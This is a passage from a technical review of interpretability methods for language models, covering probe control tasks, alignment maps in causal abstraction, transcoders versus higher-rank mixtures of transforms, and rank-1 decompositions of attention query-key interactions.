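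"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" applied a variational code and an online code to the same part-of-speech data, which has about 950,000 training labels of 45 kinds. Sending these labels without a probe takes about 5,100 kilobits. With activations from ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a difference of under 6 points. But the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, more than five times as many. The online code needed 96 and 515. At ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267, so only code length reflected their greater regularity.

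Control tasks can also be misleading, because the activations may make random labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it look unselective, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore come from easily accessible word identities as well as from an overly powerful probe.

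Researchers still use these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes selectivity among its methods. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, an MLP probe seemed to recover an object's colour in all six models tested, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But it scored 88% to 99% on control labels, so the apparent success gave no evidence that the models encoded colour.

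A useful control has to account for any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies states recorded while a language model reasons step by step. Its probes predict which of these states will help the model when inserted into a run without reasoning. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. As a control, the study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

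### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Interventions can share the problem of overpowerful probes, even though the network itself has to produce the changed output. The researcher chooses how to locate a variable in the activations, and too much freedom in that choice can make an intervention succeed on almost anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

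The method uses an invertible alignment map, which turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, and maps the result back into activations. The test succeeds if the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same exchange. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

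Their theorem holds that some alignment map gives perfect accuracy for any algorithm and any network if

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer gives different activations for different inputs
- at every layer, some activation can produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

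Roughly, because each input produces a different activation, a map of unlimited complexity can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables. After the values of those variables are exchanged between inputs, the map can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, so a perfect score is no evidence about how the network computes.

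Flexible maps can also learn to do this in practice. Sutter and colleagues had a language model complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy on Pythia 410M throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The theorem's last assumption is therefore not necessary in practice, since the result held for random networks that don't solve the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

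The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on new kinds of input and on a randomly initialised network can expose a map that performs the computation itself, instead of the model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when a linear code is reasonable to expect. Otherwise, they see no principled way yet to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

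The magnitude intervention on GRUs is also nonlinear, but much more restricted than these maps. For a 64-unit network, it has one vector for each of the 30 tokens and four for the scaling rule, about 2,200 adjustable numbers in all. The linear intervention that failed has roughly as many, so greater flexibility is unlikely to explain why the magnitude intervention succeeded. The magnitude intervention reached 87% on the 64-unit networks that stored positions by magnitude, but only 41% on those that had learned a linear code.

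## Transcoders and the assumption that each unit has rank 1

Researchers can make a transcoder as wide as they can afford, but every latent they add has the same simple form. With e_i and d_i for the encoder and decoder directions of latent i, the version of Dunefsky and colleagues computes

TC(x) = Σ_i ReLU(e_i · x + b_i) d_i + c

If we move the input by a small vector δ, an active latent's contribution changes by (e_i · δ) d_i. This change depends on δ only through the number e_i · δ, and it is always a multiple of d_i. So each latent has rank 1, and the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents.

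Like a transcoder latent, an ordinary MLP neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, but far more neurons than latents are active on each input. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and nearly all of them respond at least slightly to every input because their activation function is almost never exactly zero. The layer's Jacobian can therefore have rank 768, the dimension of the residual stream, while a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50. The assumption in doubt is that a few rank-1 units are enough on any one input.

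### A rotation in 32 dimensions

Suppose an MLP layer applies a fixed rotation Q to a 32-dimensional subspace, so that y = Qx. A small change to the input in any of the 32 directions changes the output by the same amount. A transcoder with 8 active latents can respond to changes in only 8 independent directions, so changes in the other 24 have no effect on its output. The cosine similarity between its Jacobian and Q is therefore at most √(8/32) = 0.5.

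A wide enough transcoder can still produce almost perfect outputs, because it can act as the lookup table described earlier. With one latent active on each input, its Jacobian's similarity to Q would stay at √(1/32), or about 0.18, however small the output error became.

With 32 active latents, a much smaller transcoder would be exact. It needs two latents for each of the 32 axes, one for the positive direction and one for the negative, so half of its 64 latents are active on any input. Whether the transcoder's form fits the computation therefore depends on L0, the number of active latents, as well as on the rank of each unit.

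Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than in others, which helps transcoders. If the strengths of a layer's response in its independent directions are σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest, the highest similarity that k active latents can reach is

√(Σ_{i ≤ k} σ_i² / Σ_i σ_i²)

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with about 47 active latents in a stream of 2,560 dimensions. If the layer responded equally in every direction, the similarity could be at most 0.14, so its response must be fairly concentrated. In late layers, the same number of the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder, and the limit from the formula was not far above that. Much of the transcoder's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore seems to come from the limit on rank, and the rest from the particular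 latents that training found.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried units of higher rank. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The first factor is a gate, in which φ switches most transforms off and sets the strength of the rest from one reading of the input. The matrix V_t then takes r readings of the input, and U_t writes along r directions, so the transform has rank r. In the rotation example, a single transform of rank 32 with a constant gate would match both the output and the Jacobian exactly, at an L0 of 1. Training penalises each gate's activation multiplied by the overall size of U_t V_t, so shrinking the gates while enlarging the matrices doesn't avoid the penalty.

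The best mixtures found combined five ranks, from 512 down to 32, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved. At the same total number of parameters, this did better than giving every transform the same rank. Mixtures and transcoders were fitted to the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and matched by number of parameters. Each step up in scale doubled both the parameters and the training steps, which quadrupled the compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. They were 32 times as large as those in the smallest runs and trained for 32 times as long, so they used 1,024 times as much compute.

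At a given L0, the smallest mixtures had lower error than the largest transcoders. By the proportions above, one of these small mixtures has only about 3,800 transforms and about as many parameters as 310,000 transcoder latents.

A mixture and a transcoder with the same L0 still do different amounts of computation on each input. A transform of rank r stores 2r + 1 vectors and a latent stores two, so the average transform in these mixtures has as many parameters as 83 latents. Higher-rank transforms also tend to be active more often. A mixture with 20 active transforms therefore uses at least as many parameters per input as a transcoder with about 1,700 active latents, and some of its advantage probably comes from this extra capacity. Comparing the two at equal L0 makes most sense if a person can understand one transform about as easily as one latent. Lindsey and colleagues found that the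 conditions that activate transforms are about as interpretable as those that activate latents. For example, one high-rank transform was active on Spanish text. The researchers had more trouble working out what the transforms do to the input.

The two forms also differ in more than rank. Even a rank-1 transform multiplies two readings of the input, one in the gate and one in V_t, which a single transcoder latent cannot do. Many recent language models have MLPs whose gated neurons also multiply two readings, so the multiplication could be part of the reason when a mixture fits such an MLP well. Testing a mixture made only of rank-1 transforms would help separate the effect of multiplication from the effect of higher rank.

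### Saturation and local responses

At the largest budgets, the error of the Haiku transcoders seemed to level off, but the mixtures' error did not. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the flattening may reflect poor tuning. Too little training is a less likely cause, because under the rule that Gao and colleagues found for SAEs on GPT-4, a dictionary 32 times as wide needs about 10 times as many tokens, and these transcoders trained for 32 times as long. That rule may not hold for transcoders, however. A learning rate that suited the small runs could also have been wrong for the large ones.

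The gap between the two forms is better evidence than the flattening, because it doesn't depend on the shape of one curve. Bad tuning could explain the gap only if it harmed transcoders at every size, had little effect on the mixtures, and did more damage than a 1,024-fold increase in compute could offset. That seems unlikely. However, the results are preliminary and come from one layer of one model, and the mix of ranks was the best of several that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

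They also compared Jacobians, but on a different network, the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for circuit tracing. At the same L0, the mixtures' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' similarity also appeared to fall as they got wider, while the mixtures' similarity was more stable. The rank limit helps explain why transcoders score lower, but not why they get worse with width, because at a fixed L0 the limit is the same for every width. They may get worse because wider transcoders behave more like lookup tables, with each latent covering a smaller region of the input space.

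This experiment used no penalty for mismatched Jacobians, so the mixtures' higher similarity came from their form and from fitting the outputs. The error and Jacobian results come from different networks, so they don't show that the mixtures with the lowest error on Haiku also respond most like its MLP.

### Addition by table or by rotation

Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example of what transcoders miss. Their transcoders split addition into latents for particular cases, such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them.

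For example, suppose a network places the last digit n at an angle of 36° × n on a circle. Adding 9 then means rotating by 324°. The digit 6, at 216°, moves to 540°, the same as 180°, which is the angle for 5. A lookup table needs 100 latents to cover every pair of last digits, whereas a mixture needs only ten transforms of rank 2, one for each digit added. For the last two digits, the table needs 10,000 latents and the mixture needs 100 transforms. The table gives the right answers, so a transcoder with enough latents would have a low error, but nobody could tell from the table that all the sums follow one rule.

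The best evidence for a geometric method comes from another model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues in 2026 traced the model's addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. These neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace and form patterns with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting the neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%.

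Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined three transcoders for the same layer. From each, they selected the latents that write strongly into this subspace, between 48 and 87 of them. These latents had the same periods as the neurons, and most of them closely matched a single neuron. In the transcoder with 87 such latents, removing all their contributions lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that best matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups together did far more damage than removing them separately, so the 24 may partly duplicate what the other 63 do.

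These transcoders learned periodic units even though each latent has rank 1. The neurons that carry out the geometric method have rank 1 too. The rank-1 form therefore does not force a transcoder to represent addition as a lookup table, although Anthropic's did.

### Skip transcoders and mixtures of decoders

Two other designs relax the rank limit. A skip transcoder adds one linear map that is active on every input:

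ŷ = TC(x) + Sx

The transcoder can reproduce the rotation example exactly with S alone. But S is the same for every input, so the Jacobian can change between two inputs only through the latents. With k latents active on each input, the difference between the two Jacobians has rank at most 2k. If a layer rotated 32 dimensions one way for English text and another way for French, S could match one rotation, and a few latents would have to account for the difference between the two.

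The mixture of decoders comes from Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. It first computes an ordinary hidden layer z, with as many neurons as the original MLP and no limit on how many are active. A few experts then transform z:

ŷ = Σ_n a_n W_n z

The a_n are sparse gates, much like those of a MOLT. Giving each of tens of thousands of experts its own full-size matrix would take far too many parameters, so each W_n is a shared matrix with its rows rescaled by a vector specific to that expert. Each expert has the same rank as the shared matrix, as long as none of its scaling factors is zero.

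Oldfield and colleagues fitted 108 layers of three kinds (transcoders, skip transcoders and mixtures of decoders) to four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The mixtures of decoders had about as many parameters as the transcoders and slightly fewer than the skip transcoders, and they degraded the models' predictions least at every level of sparsity. With the fewest active units, their normalised error was up to ten times smaller than that of the transcoders.

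This advantage is weaker evidence about the MLP than it might seem, because the mixture contains a dense layer as large as the one it replaces. The mixture would match the original MLP with zero error if its hidden layer copied the original neurons and its active experts together left the shared matrix unchanged. Oldfield and colleagues did find that the mixtures learn one shared expert, which applies a common transformation to every input.

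An experiment on rank supports the same conclusion. It used a related mixture trained with low-rank experts, with the number of parameters and the 32 active experts held fixed. Lowering the rank made the mixture damage the network's predictions noticeably more, so rank matters. But even the low-rank versions did far better than transcoders, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from the dense hidden layer.

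| Fitted model | Highest rank of the Jacobian with k active units | What stays dense |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | k | Nothing |
| Skip transcoder | Full | One linear map, the same for every input |
| MOLT | The sum of the active transforms' ranks | The matrices inside each active transform |
| Mixture of decoders | Full | A hidden layer as large as the original |

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms with separate parameters encourage narrower and more interpretable roles than experts that share a matrix, but they have not compared the two. Oldfield and colleagues found that single experts predict known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, about as well as transcoder latents. This helps us understand when an expert is active, but what it does depends on thousands of hidden neurons that may be as hard to interpret as the original ones.

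### Neurons in disguise

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder latents are close copies of the network's own neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. This test is demanding, because two random directions in 2,560 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

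They examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, the share of latents that were copies ranged from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Because copies are active much more often than other latents, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. Copies were much less common in the early layers of most models.

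The copies also account for nearly all of the transcoder's match with the MLP's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the copies alone had about the same similarity to the Jacobian as the full transcoder, 0.3, while the other latents together reached about 0.05. Those other latents help reconstruct the layer's output, but they do little to reproduce how that output responds to small changes in the input.

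Widening the transcoder added relatively few reproducible latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, and counted a latent as reproducible if it appeared in both. Increasing the width from 32,000 to a million latents raised the count only from 9,800 to 22,000, and about half of the 22,000 were copies of neurons. Over the same range, the share of activations that came from reproducible latents fell from 30% to 14%.

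Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that copies are the only part of a transcoder with a stable counterpart in the MLP, but this depends on the type of transcoder. The pairs above kept a fixed number of active latents. In another type, which learns a threshold for each latent, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents appeared in both runs, and only about 13,000 latents were copies. They have no explanation for the rest. These latents might correspond to real combinations of neurons, or both runs might have made the same mistakes.

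If the useful latents are mostly copies, a simpler replacement is to keep the MLP's most active neurons and drop the others. As described earlier, the pruned neurons predicted text better than transcoders only with a trained linear map on their output, and their normalised error was still higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried adding a skip connection. Across the models they tested, pruned neurons had higher normalised error than transcoders without the skip connection and lower error with it. So a few dozen of the original neurons plus two linear maps can reconstruct the output better than a transcoder with a much larger dictionary. The comparison of predictions is less fair, because the linear maps were trained to preserve the network's predictions as well as the layer's output.

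Transcoders still have advantages. For 76% of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the best latent in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder was most active on the pair itself, while the best single neuron almost never was. But a latent that reliably detects a word pair may not be part of the network's own computation.

### Whether an MLP is a mixture of transforms

Imperfect training leaves some error even when the form is right. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B with the same design and number of neurons (10,240), so an exact copy was possible. The new MLP left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. A difference of a few percentage points between two forms could therefore come from training alone. The gap between mixtures and transcoders is much harder to explain this way, because it was equivalent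 to more than a thousandfold difference in compute.

Finding the right directions also doesn't confirm that a transcoder has the right form. In *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder that matched the MLP's form, with eight active latents, recovered the neurons' output directions with the similarity of 0.709 reported earlier. A transcoder with only four active latents can't reproduce the layer, but its similarity was almost as high, at 0.661.

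The result on Haiku is good evidence that a small number of rank-1 units describes that layer poorly at these budgets, but much weaker evidence that the layer works as a mixture of linear transforms. An MLP with ReLU neurons applies one fixed linear map for each set of active neurons, so every such MLP is trivially a mixture of linear transforms. Other common activation functions behave roughly the same way. We should therefore expect mixtures to fit MLPs fairly well, whatever the MLPs compute.

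Suppose 300 unrelated neurons are all active on Spanish text. A transcoder needs about 300 active latents to reproduce them, while a mixture needs only one transform of rank 300 with a gate for Spanish. The mixture therefore does much better at equal L0, even though the network contains 300 separate rank-1 computations and no mechanism that groups them.

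## Attention patterns and rank-1 query-key features

Rank limits also matter in attention. A head scores two positions by taking the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. If the head's internal dimension is 64, the score is a sum of 64 products. The individual products have no fixed meaning, because rotating the queries and keys together can change them all without changing the score. To explain why a head attends where it does, we want a few interpretable products, such as "this token is a verb" times "that token could be its subject".

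In April 2025, *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, described an attempt at Anthropic to find such products. The team's other working methods for attention, such as multi-token transcoders, reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain how the heads form those patterns. The attempt reached a plateau, which the researchers took as a sign that they had the wrong functional form. This is probably the clearest published case of that interpretation, though they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

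### Query-key diagonalisation

In its simplest version, the method takes one head and

1. records its query vector q_i and key vector k_j at all positions i and j
2. runs the queries through one encoder and the keys through another, which gives two equally long lists of latents
3. multiplies each query-side latent by the key-side latent with the same number, and by no other
4. adds up the products to get a score for each pair of positions, and applies a softmax
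5. adjusts the encoders to reduce the squared difference between this pattern and the head's real one.

With u_f and v_f for the query-side and key-side latents numbered f, the rebuilt pattern is

â_ij = softmax_j(Σ_f u_f(q_i) v_f(k_j))

Each latent pair's table of scores has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. For example, if u_f is 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and v_f is 0, 1 and 3, the rows are (0, 1, 3), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 6). The method is called "diagonalisation" because it keeps only the diagonal of the grid of all possible pairings. With 1,000 latents on each side, a researcher would have 1,000 interactions to interpret instead of a million.

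Training also penalises the sizes of the query-side latents, the key-side latents and their products, so that few latent pairs are active at once. Another penalty helps stop latents from dying by applying when a latent's input falls below its threshold. In some variants, Jermyn and colleagues fitted all the heads in a layer together and learned weights for each latent pair's effect on each head. In others, they predicted the attention pattern without a softmax.

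### The plateau

It was hard to bring the normalised error down to about 0.25 using rank-1 pairs at an L0 well below the head's dimension. In almost every variant, about 1,000 latent pairs performed induction, which means continuing a phrase that occurred earlier. For example, after "Aunt Sally ... Aunt", an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The remaining pairs contributed almost nothing, and adding more did not lower the error at a fixed L0.

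When the method fitted a single head, most of the other latents were dead or almost never active. When it fitted a whole layer, latent pairs could lower scores as well as raise them. About half of the others raised scores and about half lowered them, and their effects cancelled out.

Jermyn and colleagues gave two possible explanations. A reasonable number of rank-1 pairs might be unable to reproduce how heads form their patterns, or something might be wrong with the training. They suspected the first and turned to units of higher rank, in which each encoder is a matrix that outputs several values. The unit's score is the dot product of the query-side and key-side values.

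### What rank 1 costs a matching head

Rank 1 might fail, for example, when a head looks for exact matches between queries and keys. Suppose these are unit vectors in 64 dimensions and the head compares them by taking their dot product. Induction heads do something similar when they compare the current token with the token before each earlier position.

If all the latent pairs can be active at once, 64 of them are enough to reproduce the head exactly, with one pair for each coordinate of the query and key (assuming the latents can take negative values). But this only writes out the head's own dot product term by term, so a low error is interesting only when L0 is well below 64.

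Now suppose only one latent pair can be active for each query and key. If its direction is at an angle θ from a matching query and key, each has a projection of cos θ onto it, and the score is cos²θ. At 30° the score is 0.75, when it should be 1. For every possible match to score at least 0.75, every direction must be within 30° of some latent pair's direction.

The directions within 30° of a given direction form a cap on the unit sphere. The cap's area is less than half that of a sphere of radius sin 30° = 1/2. In 64 dimensions, halving a sphere's radius divides its surface area by 2^63, so each cap covers less than 2^(−64) of the full sphere. A latent pair can also cover the opposite cap, because two negative readings have a positive product. Covering every direction therefore takes more than 2^63 (about nine billion billion) latent pairs.

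A single rank-64 unit reproduces the head's attention scores with an L0 of 1. But this unit is the head itself, and it takes as many readings as 64 rank-1 pairs. Higher rank would help us understand a head only if the head split into several parts that are active at different times, such as a 16-dimensional match for names and another for code. As in the comparison of MOLTs with transcoders, the number of readings matters as well as the number of active units.

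Real heads also have an easier task than matching every direction. A head that matches 1,000 different words could use one latent pair for each. Some of the induction pairs that Jermyn and colleagues found were similarly specialised, for surnames, syllables starting with C or K, or words related to directions. But queries and keys in real models do spread over many dimensions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose heads have 128 dimensions, it takes about 50 to 60 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance. Some of this variance may have no effect on attention, since a position with a very low score gets almost no weight even if its score doubles.

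### Was the form or the training at fault?

The matching example predicts that improvement slows but does not stop. If matches are equally likely in all directions and only the nearest latent pair is active, going from 1,000 randomly chosen pairs to 10,000 raises the score of a typical match from about 15% of its correct value to about 21%. Spare latents should therefore have been useful, for example for matching more kinds of words. Perhaps each one would have helped so little that the penalties outweighed the benefit. Otherwise, training failed to find these uses.

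The latent pairs that cancelled each other out are better evidence of a training problem. Switching them all off would have barely changed the error and removed their share of the penalty, so training had not reached the lowest loss available. The plateau in those runs was therefore not the lowest error that rank-1 pairs could reach, although nobody knows how much lower it could have gone.

Dead latents are also common in other models of attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) found that most units were inactive both in SAEs on attention outputs and in its own replacement for attention layers, which uses high-rank query-key circuits. The dead latents in Anthropic's model are therefore weak evidence against rank 1.

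None of the main later methods compares sums of rank-1 pairs with higher-rank units on the same heads at the same budget. Some allow every pairing, which avoids the comparison, and others measure rank in particular cases.

### Methods that allow every pairing

A dictionary trained on GPT-2 small in 2024, before the Anthropic attempt, let every query-side latent interact with every key-side latent, then learned which interactions to delete. The rebuilt attention patterns were close to the originals with an L0 of only 14 to 20 on each side and more than 99.9% of the interactions deleted. Here too, between 80% and 95% of the latents died.

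This result counts against the idea that good patterns need close to 64 products. We can collect all the terms that contain the same query-side latent:

Σ_i Σ_j u_i M_ij v_j = Σ_i u_i (Σ_j M_ij v_j)

Here M_ij is the strength of the interaction between query-side latent i and key-side latent j. With 20 active query-side latents, each head's score is a sum of at most 20 products, so about 20 rank-1 terms were enough for good patterns in the three layers tested. But the key-side reading in each product can combine many latents, which makes it harder to interpret than a single latent. The accuracy measures also differed from Anthropic's, so the two results are not directly comparable.

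*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) decomposes a head's attention score instead of fitting the attention pattern. It writes the residual stream at the query and key positions as a sum of SAE latents, a constant and the SAE's error, then multiplies out the score. This gives one term for each pairing of a query component with a key component, and the terms add up to the exact score. Researchers can list the largest terms without assuming anything about rank, but the terms explain the score for only one key position, and the attention pattern also depends on the scores for the other key positions.

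In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". "Mary" latents on the query side interact with "token after Mary" latents on the key side. Separately, query-side and key-side latents for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms are weak, so they conclude that the overall interaction has a rank of at least 2. But two rank-1 pairs could represent both parts, so the example fits query-key diagonalisation well. They mention several other contributing interactions but don't report how many would be needed to reconstruct the attention pattern.

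Other heads in the same study look more like the matching head. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to the fruit when the two agree, and others when they disagree. The same heads also help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A rank-1 description might need a separate latent pair for each kind of agreement.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights themselves into rank-1 pieces, using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input. Any query-side piece may interact with any key-side piece, and most pieces span several heads. For example, a query-side piece that responds to some forms of "to be" interacts with two key-side pieces, one of which helps to detect phrases such as "it is". Pairing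 each query-side piece with only one key-side piece would require two copies of it. Bushnaq and colleagues usually found single pieces interpretable without grouping them into higher-rank components. This is encouraging for rank-1 descriptions, but it doesn't show whether higher-rank pieces would have done better.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also describes attention through pairs of query and key features. It measures how well rules built from increasing numbers of these pairs predict when a latent is active, but again does not compare them with a higher-rank alternative.

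### Measuring the rank of one behaviour

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, estimate the rank that a head uses for a property chosen in advance. For each query q, they take one key k⁺ that matches it on this property and another key k⁻ that does not, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compute

ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

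The estimated rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the squared size of ΔC. On small attention heads trained on data with known properties, the estimate was correct as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent the properties separately.

Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. Some heads find the box using the order in which the objects appeared, and the component for order usually had rank 2 or 3. The component for matching the object's identity usually had rank 9 or 10. Exchanging both components of the key between the correct box and another box moved most of the attention, while exchanging random components of the same size had almost no effect. About a dozen of the head's 128 dimensions therefore carry most of the information for this task.

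Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, and found that each category had rank 1. But this result may follow from the method, because all the queries for one category represent the same request and are probably close to a single vector q̄. ΔC is then close to q̄ times the difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 regardless of how the head works.

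We also can't tell from a measured rank of 10 whether a head uses one indivisible ten-dimensional unit or ten separate rank-1 pairs. In the small trained heads with enough dimensions, each component of a property interacted mainly with its own counterpart, as query-key diagonalisation assumes. But the components in that experiment were independent by construction, and those of real features may not be.

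*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) splits a head's query-key matrix into its independent directions. It then removes contributions from earlier components, one direction at a time, until the head stops attending to a chosen position. On three tasks in small models, most of the signals found this way used a single direction. This suggests that rank-1 explanations often work for single attention decisions.

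However, removing a small part of an attention score can change which position a head attends to most. Suppose that one position scores 12, with 3 coming from each of four directions, and the only other position scores 10. The head gives the first position 88% of its attention. Removing one of the four directions lowers that position's score to 9 and its share of the attention to 27%. The method by Franco and colleagues can therefore find a single direction that matters to the attention pattern even if that direction could not reproduce the pattern alone.

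### Attempts to compare ranks

Before trying diagonalisation, Jermyn and colleagues had built a method that could have settled the question, because it did not fix the rank in advance. It trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original one, with a penalty on each head of

(‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)^β, where 1/2 < β < 1

The norm ‖W‖ is the sum of the strengths of a matrix's independent directions. This penalty should put unrelated rank-1 behaviours in separate heads and keep a single high-rank behaviour together. Suppose β is 0.75 and every direction has a strength of 1. The penalty for ten unrelated behaviours is 10 in separate heads and (10 × 10)^0.75, or about 32, in a single head. The penalty for an induction behaviour that matches ten directions and copies ten others is also about 32 in one head. Splitting that behaviour into rank-1 heads would raise the penalty to 100, because each pair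 of a matched direction and a copied one would need its own head.

The new layer contained some heads for single associations and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers thought poor training was the most likely reason and moved on to simpler experiments.

He et al. came closest to a comparison at equal budget. They replaced attention layers with thousands of units that each write in one direction, with only a few dozen active per token. Groups of units share a query-key circuit, so a 64-dimensional circuit shared by 64 units has as many parameters as 64 separate one-dimensional circuits. On Pythia-160M, whose heads have 64 dimensions, using fewer than 64 dimensions per circuit with the same number of parameters made the error much worse. He et al. suggest that the network's own attention units may be multidimensional.

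But each of these units applies its own softmax. A rank-1 unit scores every key as u(q)v(k), so it puts the keys in the same order for all queries with a positive u and reverses that order for queries with a negative u. It therefore can't attend to a different match for each query. Diagonalisation instead adds the rank-1 scores of many latent pairs before a single softmax, so it can order the keys differently for every query. The experiment shows that one product is too few for a whole attention pattern, but not how many are needed.

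The question was still open at Anthropic in May 2026, when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented a tool for studying individual heads in *HeadVis*. They suspected that a sum of rank-1 heads could not approximate every real head well. They thought most attention units might have ranks of 2 to 6, but some might need nearly the full dimension of a head. Their rank-1 heads also write in a single direction, a stricter limit than the one in diagonalisation.

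A proposed candidate for a unit of high rank is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. It also attends to relevant content in other contexts, such as sentiment classification and dialogue. The evidence that it has high rank is mixed, because its key matrix maps several unrelated features for relevant content to similar directions, so a single rank-1 pair might read many of them at once.

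Another head attends from a country to cities outside it. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Queries for countries had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys for their own cities and close to zero with the keys for other cities. One rank-1 pair per country, with only one pair active at a time, could describe this behaviour, but Luger and colleagues think the head also does other things.

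## Models restricted to one position, one head or one layer

Attention moves information between positions, so a fitted model that reads only one position may lack some of the information that determines its target. A fitted model whose latents are each restricted to one head or one layer may still receive all the input it needs, but it has fewer ways to use that input.

### The floor from missing input

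Let s be what the fitted model receives and y its target. For any model f, however large,

E[(y − f(s))²] = E[Var(y | s)] + E[(E[y | s] − f(s))²]

The second term is zero when f predicts the average target for each s. The first term doesn't contain f, so no choice of f can lower it. It is the average variance of the target among cases with the same s, and it equals R(f_best) in the earlier breakdown of the error.

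Suppose a component adds a number from the current position to one from the previous position, y = x_t + x_{t−1}, and the two are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The best prediction from x_t alone is x_t itself, which leaves a squared error of 1. Since y has a variance of 2, a model that sees only x_t cannot get its normalised error below 0.5, however many latents it has.

Neighbouring positions in real text are rarely independent. If x_t and x_{t−1} have correlation ρ, the best prediction becomes (1 + ρ)x_t and the normalised error falls to (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8 the error is only 0.1, even though half of the component's input comes from a position the model never receives. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a component uses input from only one position.

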